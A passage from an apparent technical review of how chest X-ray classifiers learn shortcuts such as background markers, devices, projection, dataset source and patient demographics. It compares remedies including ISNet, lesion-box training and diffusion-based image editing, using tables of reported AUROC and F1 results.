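The shape did not affect ISNet, although its input included the whole image. Masking gave the same protection but a lower score. A standard classifier trained without planted shapes scored 0.546. Bassi and colleagues think ISNet beat even this classifier because the training images, which came from mixed sources, already contained natural background cues.

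GAIN's failure shows that a network can keep the penalty on its attribution map low and still use the background. Grad-CAM builds its map from a late layer of the network, where each position also carries information from the surrounding pixels. The earlier layers could move information about the shape to a position over the lungs, and the map would look clean. LRP traces attribution back to the pixels, which should make this much harder. GAIN doesn't always fail this way. In the Faster ISNet study, planted cues in the dog photographs had no effect on its scores.

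The shapes were an ideal target for the method because they were localised and outside the lungs. ISNet's perfect resistance to them is strong evidence that it can suppress a marker in the corner of an image, but doesn't show whether it can suppress a scanner's noise or a chest drain that crosses the lung.

### COVID-19 and tuberculosis at other hospitals

Bassi and colleagues also trained the networks without planted shapes and tested them on images from other hospitals. The COVID-19 task had three classes: COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. For tuberculosis, all the positive training images came from the TB Portals collection and all the healthy ones from CheXpert.

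| Method | COVID-19 task, macro F1 | COVID-19 task, average AUROC | Tuberculosis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.546 | 0.808 | 0.576 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| RRR | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| GAIN | 0.466 | 0.724 | 0.676 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.809 |

On internal tuberculosis images, the standard classifier had a macro F1 above 0.985 and ISNet had 0.974. On external images, the standard classifier fell to 0.566 and ISNet to 0.738. As with BackMix, the slightly lower internal score and much higher external score suggest that ISNet relies less on a shortcut.

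These results also show how masked and full images compare on external data after training on heavily confounded sources, which the COVID-19 studies of masking did not test. Masking raised the macro F1 by 0.10, but the AUROC for COVID-19 was 0.846 with masking and 0.860 without, a difference well within the margin of error. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the masked model may have learned from the shape of the lungs. In the Faster ISNet study, attribution maps for the masked model highlighted the edges of the lungs and the erased background. ISNet does not add these cues because it leaves the image whole.

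The external COVID-19 test had 1,295 images of other pneumonia. The standard classifier labelled 608 of them as COVID-19, while ISNet did so for only four. That is surprisingly few, given that Bassi and colleagues describe the two diseases as difficult to tell apart. ISNet may have learned real differences between them, but it could also have used cues within the lungs that reveal an image's source, such as contrast or sharpness, which the penalty does not discourage.

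ISNet should help less when the background is not misleading. For this reason, Bassi and colleagues included CheXpert in their experiments, a large single-source dataset without strong background bias. CheXpert does contain chest drains, but ISNet's penalty does not apply to the parts that lie over the lungs.

### Training with many findings

ISNet's training time grows with the number of classes because each class needs its own map. This hardly matters for three classes, but datasets such as ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert have 14 labels. Faster ISNet computes only one or two maps per image, however many classes there are. Bassi and colleagues tested three versions on the same external COVID-19 images.

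| Version | Maps computed for each training image | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ISNet | One for every class | 0.773 |
| Selective | One, for the log-odds of the lowest-scoring class | 0.770 |
| Stochastic | One, for a randomly chosen class | 0.731 |
| Dual | Two, each combining all the classes | 0.715 |

The selective version works with a single map because the log-odds of one class depend on the scores of all the others, so a background cue that changes any score tends to show up in the map. The stochastic version picks the highest-scoring class half of the time and otherwise picks one of the other classes at random, with equal probability. The dual version needs a second map, which counts only positive contributions, because positive relevance from one class can cancel negative relevance from another in the first map.

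The new versions are about as fast as the original with up to three classes, 10 to 20 times faster with 30, and about 50 times faster with 120. For the dog photographs, which had 120 breeds, they cut the estimated training time from two months to about a day. The selective version is the obvious choice for COVID-19 because it almost matches the original. But with 120 breeds, the dual version was the best of the three until the team added penalties on maps from the network's intermediate layers.

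### When the map improves and the diagnosis does not

Viviano and colleagues tested whether moving a model's attribution into the right region makes it generalise better. In their experiments on cardiomegaly and pneumonia, described earlier for masked images, they linked disease to hospital or projection during training and reversed the link in the test. They also compared four ways of discouraging a network from using the background while still training it on full images.

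Two of these methods, RRR and GradMask, penalise gradients outside the chosen region. RRR uses the gradient of the two classes' summed log-probabilities, and GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. The other two methods, ActDiff and the adversarial method, use the network's internal features instead of attribution maps. Both run the network on each image and on a copy with scrambled background pixels. ActDiff penalises the difference between the two sets of features. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two sets apart, and trains the classifier to produce features that the second network can't tell apart.

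The team first tested the methods on artificial images containing one or two crosses, with a small box in the corner that indicated the correct answer. When the box switched sides in the test images, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of images from opposite classes wrongly. All four methods reduced the network's reliance on the box, although training with RRR and GradMask was unstable. Networks whose saliency maps overlapped more with the crosses also scored better.

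This relationship disappeared on X-rays. To measure overlap, the team selected as many of the highest-attribution pixels as there were pixels in the mask, then divided the area these shared with the mask by their combined area. A value of 1 is a perfect match. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with overlap calculated from gradient maps.

| Training method | Cardiomegaly, AUROC | Cardiomegaly, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
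|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

For pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but did no better than guessing. ActDiff had the highest AUROC, but its maps overlapped slightly less with the disease than the ordinary network's did. For cardiomegaly, GradMask and ActDiff improved the maps considerably but raised the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.04, about as much as it varied between training runs.

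The team also trained the networks on data where neither hospital nor projection predicted disease. GradMask then barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.93 to 0.94 for cardiomegaly and from 0.76 to 0.75 for pneumonia. ActDiff lowered it to 0.63 for cardiomegaly and 0.60 for pneumonia. A gradient penalty is therefore fairly safe when a developer isn't sure whether there is a shortcut, but forcing the internal features to match can seriously harm performance.

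Viviano and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch between saliency maps and performance. A misleading cue can lie inside the mask, where these methods do not penalise it. A filter that a CNN learns from the lungs may also respond to similar patterns elsewhere, so a map can highlight the shoulders even if the network never learned to use them as a cue.

These findings don't contradict the results for ISNet. Viviano and colleagues did not test LRP, and they trained on only 5,542 images for cardiomegaly and 2,696 for pneumonia. Their pneumonia task was also harder for any method that works on regions, because the projection changes the appearance of the whole chest. But the experiments do undermine the use of a better map as evidence of a better model, so ISNet's scores on external images are much more convincing than its maps.

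The same caution applies to newer penalties. *Learning To Focus* (Hossain, 2026) reports better classification and more anatomically focused attention on eight medical imaging datasets, including X-rays. Training a network to focus on anatomy should improve its focus, so evidence about whether it relies on shortcuts has to come from tests where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

### Training on marked lesions

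A lung mask leaves a lot of tissue unrelated to the disease. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) used boxes around the disease itself. They collected 34,501 X-rays from one institution, and two radiologists checked each image for nine findings and marked the location of any they found.

The team trained one network, CheXNet, on yes-or-no labels for whole images. They trained another, CheXDet, to draw a box around each suspicious area and estimate the probability of each disease inside it. CheXDet's score for an image is the highest probability in any of its boxes. CheXDet takes the whole X-ray as input, but its training rewards it for locating the disease correctly.

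On internal images, the two networks did about equally well once they had at least 40% of the training data. The external results were very different for some findings. The table shows AUROCs on PadChest.

| Finding | CheXNet | CheXDet |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Nodule | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Mass | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.91 | 0.91 |
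| Pleural effusion | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The first four differences are statistically significant. On a set of ChestX-ray14 images that radiologists had relabelled, the AUROC for fractures was 0.51 for CheXNet and 0.67 for CheXDet. CheXNet had scored 0.93 for fractures on images from the original hospital, so it had learned something that worked there but was barely better than chance on the ChestX-ray14 images.

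More training data did not solve the problem. When Luo and colleagues added 179,919 CheXpert images to CheXNet's training set, its AUROC for fractures stayed at 0.51 on the ChestX-ray14 images and rose only to 0.58 on PadChest. A version of CheXDet trained on about 5,800 images reached 0.66 and 0.74, respectively. CheXpert's automatic labels may have limited the benefit of the extra images.

The boxes may not explain the whole improvement, because CheXDet also had a different architecture and used input images 768 pixels wide instead of 512. Higher resolution should help most with small signs such as fractures and nodules, where CheXDet had its largest gains. Training CheXNet's architecture at the higher resolution would show how much of the improvement came from resolution.

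Luo and colleagues also measured how accurately each network located disease, using boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps for CheXNet. On external images, CheXDet scored 0.79 for locating cardiomegaly and CheXNet scored 0.08, yet the two networks had the same AUROC for cardiomegaly on PadChest. For nodules, their location scores were almost identical (0.30 and 0.31), but CheXDet had a much higher AUROC. The location test used different images from the AUROC test, and Grad-CAM maps are too coarse to produce accurate boxes. Even so, the results show the same mismatch that Viviano and colleagues found.

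CheXDet still did worse on external images than on internal ones, and Luo and colleagues believe it also used shortcuts, though fewer than CheXNet. Marking lesions is also expensive, because only a radiologist can reliably mark a faint fracture, whereas a program can produce lung masks for hundreds of thousands of images.

### Can an attribution map certify a model?

Researchers often present attribution maps as evidence that a model is sound. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven attribution methods to its own chest X-ray classifier and concluded that the predictions came from relevant anatomy, not cues specific to the dataset. For pneumothorax, the maps highlighted the edge of the lung, where the disease appears but where a chest drain can also lie. The maps therefore don't rule out that the classifier relied on the drain, the best-known shortcut for this diagnosis.

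*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) describes a patient with an enlarged heart and an implanted device, for whom the map highlighted the heart and not the device. The study treats such examples as a source of hypotheses, because the choice of images affects the impression they give and the maps do not prove what caused the output.

Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps are a poor way to spot a model's mistakes. They examined 303,768 decisions by each of two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on images from the training hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On CheXpert images, the most strongly highlighted point of the DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map lay inside the diseased area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point.

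The team then built an error detector from the network's confidence and from how much its output changed when they mirrored the image. Adding a measure of how strongly the map concentrated on the chest barely changed the detector's AUROC at the training hospital, but in Hanoi it lowered the DenseNet-121 detector's AUROC by 0.023. Among findings with similar confidence, the wrong ones had slightly more chest-centred maps at the training hospital, while the correct ones did in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the training hospital shifted the error estimates in the wrong direction in Hanoi.

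One reason why maps add so little is mathematical. Many CNNs, including DenseNet-121, finish by averaging each internal feature over the image and taking a weighted sum of the averages. Taking the weighted sum at each position first and averaging afterwards gives the same result:

class score = constant + average of the class activation map

Grad-CAM shows the positive part of this map. Because the map is the score spread over the image, it cannot serve as an independent check on the score. If a network is confident and wrong, the map must contain strong evidence somewhere, and in this study it was usually in the chest. The equation does not apply to the vision transformer, but its maps were no more useful.

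A model can also fail at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to which part of the image it relies on. At Stanford, the DenseNet-121 still ranked patients with oedema well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but the cut-off chosen at the training hospital was far too high, so the share of oedema cases the model caught fell from 42% to under 1%. Chapagai and colleagues cite *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which Mamun and colleagues similarly found that, at external hospitals, the attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable while the predicted probabilities became less reliable.

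This research concerns individual errors, and maps can still help show what a model generally relies on. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, saw that maps highlighted laterality markers, then tested the markers' effect by swapping them. A suspicious map is a good reason to investigate a model, but it is still worth investigating further when the maps look normal.

### The right place and the wrong feature

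An attribution map does not show whether the network responded to a pixel's brightness, an edge through it or the grain of the surrounding area. Suppose one network detects pneumonia from pale patches in the lungs, and another predicts it from the noise pattern that a portable scanner leaves in the same pixels. Attribution maps for both networks could highlight the lungs, although only the first network has learned anything about pneumonia.

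An attribution penalty can even produce the second kind of network. The scanner's noise appears both inside and outside the lungs, but the factor (1 − M) in the general loss is zero inside them, so relying on noise there isn't penalized. A network that first reads the noise from the whole image can therefore reduce the penalty by reading it only from the lungs, with little or no increase in its classification loss. Its attribution map would then look ideal even though its diagnosis still depended on the scanner.

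The larger heart shadow in AP images poses a similar problem. A network's maps will centre on the heart whether it labels every large heart shadow as cardiomegaly or has learned to allow for the projection. Boxes around the disease don't remove this ambiguity, since a box around a pneumothorax may also contain part of the drain.

Editing one feature at a time can settle whether a model relies on it. Bassi and colleagues could do this easily with their geometric shapes because they had added the shapes themselves. Removing a real drain is harder because the edit has to fill in the lung behind it without adding or hiding any disease.

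## Can edited images teach a model to ignore devices and other misleading cues?

Image editing could address cues that a lung mask leaves in place, such as a drain that crosses the lung. A generative model can erase the drain and fill in the tissue behind it, or add a drain to the X-ray of a patient who never had one. Developers can use the edited images to test a classifier, or add them to its training data so that drains no longer predict pneumothorax. But the generative model is trained on the same hospital archives as the classifier. If drains and pneumothoraces usually appear together in those archives, editing the drain may also change the pneumothorax.

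### How a diffusion model edits an X-ray

Most recent editors are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images. During training, a program mixes each X-ray with random noise:

noisy image = √a × X-ray + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over many steps, so the X-ray gradually disappears. At a = 0.64, for example, the X-ray has a weight of 0.8 and the noise has a weight of 0.6. A network learns to predict the noise in each mixture. To create a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise.

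To edit a real X-ray, the program can add only part of the noise, so that the patient's overall anatomy survives, and then remove it with the help of a text prompt such as "right pleural effusion". At each step, the network predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

A larger w makes the image follow the prompt more closely, often at the cost of quality.

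A text prompt does not limit where an editor changes an image. When Pérez-García and colleagues used a text-only editor to remove a pneumothorax, it removed the chest drain too. A mask can confine the change, because the program can restore the original image outside the mask after each editing step. This sometimes leaves a visible border, so their editor, RadEdit, uses two masks. The prompt acts only inside an "edit" mask around the pneumothorax. A "keep" mask covers the drain, where the program likewise restores the original after each step. The rest of the image can adjust slightly to blend in. RadEdit's approach works only where the drain and the disease occupy different pixels.

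### Removing the disease and keeping the cue

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to test classifiers, not to train them. For pneumothorax, they chose CANDID-PTX, a dataset in which only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. The test set had 16 such images, and the team made 628 more by erasing pneumothoraces and keeping the drains. For COVID-19, they erased the signs of disease from 2,774 positive images but kept the laterality markers and other traces of the source. A perfect classifier would label every edited image negative.

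| Task | Training data | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Both from the same Spanish collection | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Another dataset, with pneumothoraces and drains outlined | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The classifiers trained on the more biased data failed on most of the edited images. The other two served as controls, since they should also have failed if the editor had left the disease in place. They failed much less often. The control for pneumothorax still lost 12 percentage points, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to some remaining reliance on drains, though incomplete edits could also contribute.

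The team also used a model trained on X-rays and reports to compare the change in each image with the intended change in its description, and discarded edits that did not match well enough. They warn that this model may have biases of its own.

RadEdit can also test the segmentation networks that produce the lung masks other remedies depend on. The team used it to add dense patches of disease to images of healthy lungs whose true outlines they already had. On the edited images, the Dice score of a network trained mostly on healthy patients fell from 0.97 to 0.86, and that of a network trained on the more varied CheXmask collection fell from 0.96 to 0.88.

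### Erasing and adding pacemakers and drains

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, edited the device and left the disease unchanged. They guided the edits with a classifier that recognises the device instead of a text prompt. At each step, their program estimates the finished image and adjusts it to lower the classifier's score for a device such as a pacemaker, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. The program also makes its own mask by finding where the estimate differs most from the original, then restores the original image everywhere else.

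To stop the editor from also changing the disease, the team trained the device classifier only on patients who had the disease, so it could not use the presence of disease to recognise a device. It could still use the severity of the disease if patients with devices tend to be sicker.

To test whether the edits reveal a shortcut, Weng and colleagues trained diagnostic models on data where 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased patients had the device. At 50%, the device did not predict the disease. They then added or removed the device in a balanced set of test images and measured how much each model's output changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

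| Disease and device | Diseased patients with the device | AUROC, same link as in training | AUROC, no link | Average change after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
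| Pneumothorax, drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The output changed more when the training data had a stronger link, as expected if the edits measure reliance on the device. But it changed by 0.12 for pacemakers even when there was no link. These changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so they probably come from the editing itself. A change of 0.15 in a model with unknown training data would therefore be weak evidence of a shortcut.

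Drains also seem harder to erase than to add. In the model trained with the strongest link between drains and pneumothorax, adding a drain raised the predicted probability of pneumothorax by 0.22 on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04. This may be because the edits left traces of the drain. Weng and colleagues suggest adding edited images to the training data, but they did not test this.

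### Filling in tubes on children's X-rays

In *PCXR-Copilot*, Li, Girten and colleagues (2026) built a system for children in intensive care, whose X-rays often show many devices. The team marked the devices on 1,000 images from Boston Children's Hospital and found a median of 19 per image. One network segments the devices, with a Dice score of 0.78, and another, LaMa, fills the gaps left by removing them. LaMa fills the whole gap in a single pass, unlike a diffusion model. It leaves everything outside the mask unchanged, so it cannot alter signs of disease elsewhere in the image.

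Filling in the devices reduced the brightness difference between them and the surrounding tissue by 67%. Traces remained where the mask missed part of a thin tube or several devices overlapped. It is harder to tell whether the new tissue is correct, because the hospital has no matching X-rays of the same children without their devices.

The system estimates pulmonary oedema from the average brightness of the lungs, which pale devices can raise. The correlation between this estimate and the share of the lungs covered by devices fell from 0.126 to 0.049 after the devices were filled in. The correlation was already weak, and the estimate is a simple average rather than the output of a trained classifier, so the result doesn't show whether filling in tubes would stop a network from relying on them. Training a network to locate the erased devices would be a useful check. If it succeeded, a diagnostic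 model could use the traces left by filling as a shortcut.

### Repainting the background in another hospital's style

*MaskMedPaint* keeps the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis and uses a diffusion model to repaint the rest in the style of the hospital where the classifier will be used. It needs about 100 unlabeled images from that hospital. Region exchange uses real backgrounds instead of generated ones.

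The diffusion model first trains on labelled images from the original hospital, with the disease named in each prompt. It then learns to associate a placeholder phrase with backgrounds from the target hospital. It repaints training images using prompts that contain both the disease name and the placeholder. The classifier trains on the original and repainted images together.

The team tested the method on a transfer from MIMIC-CXR to ChestX-ray14. The table shows average AUROCs over five labels.

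| Training images | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.714 | 0.490 |
| Masked | 0.651 | 0.459 |
| CutMix | 0.716 | 0.448 |
| Mixup | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| MaskMedPaint | 0.706 | 0.546 |

MaskMedPaint had the best external score, but 0.546 is barely better than guessing. The classifiers had only 1,408 original training images, which may partly explain this. Sutariya and Petersen's models were trained on far more MIMIC-CXR images and did much better at Stanford, although on a different set of findings. The ranking of methods in such weak classifiers is poor evidence of how they would compare in a useful one.

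An experiment on skin photographs shows how a diffusion model used to edit images can reproduce a misleading link. In the training data, every malignant lesion had a ruler beside it and no benign lesion did. After the model repainted the images, 53% of the malignant ones and 39% of the benign ones had a ruler. The link was much weaker but still present, perhaps because the prompt named the diagnosis and the model had learned to associate malignancy with rulers. The classifier trained on both the repainted images and the originals, where the link was perfect. Its accuracy on images where the link was reversed was 34%, compared with 15% without repainting and 39% with masking.

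Generated images also help much less than the same number of real ones. On bird photographs, adding 2,500 repainted images helped about as much as adding 100 real images from the target setting.

### One disease as a cue for another

A classifier can also use one disease as a shortcut for another. Very sick patients often have several findings, so a network can lower its training loss by, for example, raising its pneumonia score whenever it detects a pleural effusion. Many chest X-ray models predict a dozen or more findings from the same internal features, which makes this shortcut easy to learn. The model will then raise false alarms for patients who have only one of the two diseases.

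A lung mask can't remove a shortcut when the misleading cue is another disease in the lungs. A mask that hid a tumour to improve the diagnosis of pneumonia would make the tumour impossible to diagnose. Region exchange moves both diseases together, and a penalty on background attribution applies to neither.

*RoentMod* tested this by adding one disease at a time to real X-rays. Its editor combines RoentGen, a diffusion model trained on MIMIC-CXR, with a general image-editing program, and follows a text prompt without using a mask. A radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% realistic. For six of the eight diseases, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of images. The rates were lower for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the team dropped both. The readers saw no real images for comparison, which may have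 made their judgements too favourable.

The team then edited X-rays without any findings and compared the outputs of four published models before and after the edits. They converted each output to a percentile of the model's usual scores. Adding one disease tended to raise the scores for the others. In Ark+, a large model trained on several datasets, adding a lung mass raised the other scores by 20 to 58 percentile points. The effect was smaller in a model trained only on ChestX-ray14.

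The models' higher scores for cardiomegaly on the edited images were often correct, because the readers found it in 92% of images edited to show oedema and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show other diseases, although the prompts had not requested it. Heart failure can cause both oedema and cardiomegaly, so an editor trained on hospital images may have learned to add them together. The models could also have responded to traces of the editing. Running the same X-rays through the editor with a prompt for a normal chest would help to measure this effect.

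### Training on added diseases

The team next trained a DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real images from ChestX-ray14 and about 136,000 synthetic ones. To make the synthetic images, they generated normal X-rays with RoentGen and added diseases with RoentMod. If a prompt did not mention a disease, the team set that disease's label to the share of such images in which the readers had found it, to account for the unrequested cardiomegaly. The table compares the AUROC of this model with that of a public DenseNet-121 trained only on real ChestX-ray14 images.

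| Finding | ChestX-ray14, real only | ChestX-ray14, with synthetic | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with synthetic | CheXpert, real only | CheXpert, with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Oedema | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
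| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Most external scores improved, but reduced reliance on shortcuts may not be the main reason. Removing a useful shortcut should lower the internal score, but the internal scores rose more than most of the external ones. The largest internal gains were for oedema and hernia, which appear in only 0.4% and 0.3% of the ChestX-ray14 images the team used. The synthetic images supplied thousands of extra examples of both. The public model also had a different training procedure, so a fairer comparison would train the same network on the same real images without the synthetic ones.

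In a repeat of the editing test, adding one disease had much less effect on the new model's scores for the others. But the test used the same editor as the training, so the model may have learned to recognise how RoentMod draws each disease. The training also created a milder shortcut in the opposite direction. Each synthetic image had only one requested disease, and the model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, which could be a problem for the sickest patients.

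### How good are the edits?

Nobody can photograph a patient as they would have looked without a drain at the same moment, so researchers judge edits indirectly. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used four measures:

- Effectiveness: separate classifiers check that the requested feature changed and that others did not.
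- Composition: the image should stay the same when the editor receives no request for a change.
- Reversibility: making an edit and then undoing it should restore the original.
- Realism: the edited images as a group should resemble real ones.

Their editor, RadCF, is closely related to a diffusion model. It takes the projection, age, sex and effusion status as separate inputs instead of a text prompt. RadCF first converts an X-ray into noise using the patient's actual details, then changes one detail and converts the noise back into an image. It needs no mask, so it can make changes that affect the whole chest.

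On ChestX-ray14, RadCF successfully changed the projection in 99.6% of images but effusion in only 66%, as measured by the team's classifiers. When six public classifiers were used on the same images, the success rate for effusion was between 32% and 47%. Their rankings of the editing methods were largely the same, so these scores are more useful for comparing editors than for judging a single editor.

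Devices are still difficult to edit. On a Brazilian dataset, edits to add or remove a device succeeded 73% of the time. The classifiers found the original effusion status in 77% of these images, compared with 79% after editing sex and 76% after editing age. If editing devices often changed effusions too, the 77% should be clearly lower than the other two figures. But this is a weak check, because the effusion classifier had an AUROC of only 0.66 on AP images.

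### Training on both projections

Xing and colleagues also tested whether edited images can remove a shortcut that affects the whole image. They selected ChestX-ray14 images so that projection predicted effusion. In the most biased set, 81% of the PA images but 0.6% of the AP images showed an effusion. They trained classifiers on this set plus several kinds of extra images, including copies of the training images with the projection changed but the effusion label kept. They then changed the projection of the test images and counted how often the diagnosis changed.

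| Extra training images | Diagnoses that changed | AUROC, real images | AUROC, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Duplicates of the rarer combinations | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 |
| Crops, rotations and similar changes | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| Copies with the projection changed | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 |

Training on the edited copies brought the rate close to the 7% that the team measured in a classifier trained on data with no added bias. The team used one version of RadCF for training and another for testing, which avoids the most direct form of the problem with RoentMod's test, though the two versions could still share some errors. The AUROC on real images hardly improved, and the team did not test the classifiers at another hospital. The evidence that edited images reduced reliance on projection is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improved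 diagnosis.

RadCF can separate only the details that someone has recorded. If AP patients are sicker in ways that the labels don't capture, the editor may learn to associate AP images with worse disease, and add or remove signs of disease when it changes the projection. The edited copy would keep its old label, so the classifier would learn to ignore a real sign of disease. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that images and labels alone cannot rule out such hidden links.

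## Which shortcuts remain when only the lungs are left?

A lung mask removes markers, borders and shoulders, but a scanner's noise and contrast settings also affect the pixels inside the lungs, and so do the patient's age and sex. Remedies for these cues need information other than location, such as a record of which patients have the cue, or a sample of images in which the cue doesn't predict the disease.

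### Naming the dataset from the heart and lungs

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to recognise which of the four large public datasets an image came from. They used 100,000 frontal images from each dataset, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. To make the images alike, they used the same size, file format and compression for all of them and standardised the brightness of each. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

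A segmentation network outlined 14 structures in each image, and the team used these outlines to make four versions of each image. The table shows average F1 scores, which are close to accuracy here because the four datasets are equally represented.

| Version | What remains | ResNet50 | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | A rectangle around the lungs, with the upper corners blacked out | 99.3% | 97.8% | 95.4% |
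| Heart and lungs | Only the pixels of the lungs, heart, aorta and hilum | 99.0% | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Organ map | The shape of each structure, without any X-ray pixels | 86.6% | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Contours | Thin outlines of the structures | 88.6% | 86.3% | 61.3% |

With only the heart and lungs visible, ResNet50 identified an image's source dataset 98.96% of the time, almost as often as with the whole crop. It could identify the source of most images from the shapes alone, partly because hospitals frame the chest differently. The left lung fills 16.8% of the average PadChest image but only 12.2% of the average CheXpert image.

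Dack and Dai then tested what the network was using inside the heart and lungs. When they cut these images into patches and shuffled the patches, the score was still 96.1%. When they shuffled the individual pixels, it fell to 57.8%. Shuffling pixels destroys texture but preserves the number of pixels at each brightness level, including the black pixels, whose number depends on the size of the mask. Brightness and mask size are therefore enough for the network to do much better than guessing, and texture probably accounts for most of the rest of the score.

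Randomly changing the images during training hardly helped. With 13 kinds of brightness and texture changes, such as blurring, the score for the heart and lungs was 97.3%. Adding Mixup lowered it only to 95.1%.

Some of these cues may come from how the datasets were prepared, not from the hospitals' scanners. For example, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images were already compressed JPEGs, and converting the other two datasets to the same format does not undo any earlier processing. The distinction matters little to a developer who combines the datasets, because both kinds of cue reveal an image's source.

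### Race, sex and age

Networks can also recognise patient characteristics such as race, which brightness levels alone can reveal. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained CNNs to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). The AUROC was 0.96–0.99 on internal tests and 0.89–0.98 at other hospitals.

Banerjee and colleagues could not find a simple explanation for how the networks recognised race. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.55, and predicting it from the disease labels gave at most 0.61. Limiting the brightness of the palest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUROC for Black patients at 0.94 or higher. Networks also recognised race after a filter had removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray.

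The team tested a network on segmented images to see where the information lay. Its AUROC was 0.93–0.94 on full images, 0.85–0.87 with the lungs removed and 0.68–0.74 with only the lungs. The network had trained on full images, so the lungs-only result probably underestimates how much information the lungs contain. Another network, trained on only the central ninth of each image, distinguished White patients from the others with an AUROC of 0.82.

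In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020), a CNN predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.96 in 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. Predicting whether these patients were at least 63 was harder, with an AUROC of 0.72. On the much larger MIMIC-CXR dataset, a CNN recognised patients aged 60 or over with an AUROC of 0.90. Another recognised patients insured by Medicaid, a US programme for people on low incomes, with an AUROC of 0.70. Age alone predicted Medicaid coverage equally well, so the network may have inferred it from signs of age.

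Jabbour and colleagues used whole images, and their attribution maps highlighted breast tissue, shoulder blades, bones and joints. A lung mask would remove only some of this information, because breast tissue and ribs overlap the lungs.

### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

These studies trained networks to recognise the dataset or the patient's characteristics, so they don't show that a diagnostic model relies on this information. It is especially hard to tell whether a model that uses age is taking a shortcut, because age affects the risk of many diseases.

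In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested for shortcut learning by varying how much age information a model encodes. They reasoned that if a model uses age as a shortcut, encoding more age information should make its errors depend more on age. They count the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

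Their network has one set of internal features and two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. During training, they multiplied the age output's effect on the shared features by a chosen number. A positive number makes the features encode age more strongly, a negative one removes age information, and zero gives an ordinary diagnostic model. They trained five networks at each of 25 values, for a total of 125 networks per test.

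They then froze each network's features and trained a new layer to predict age from them. For pleural effusion on ChestX-ray14, the ordinary model's features predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years. A network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years, and always guessing the average age gave 13.6.

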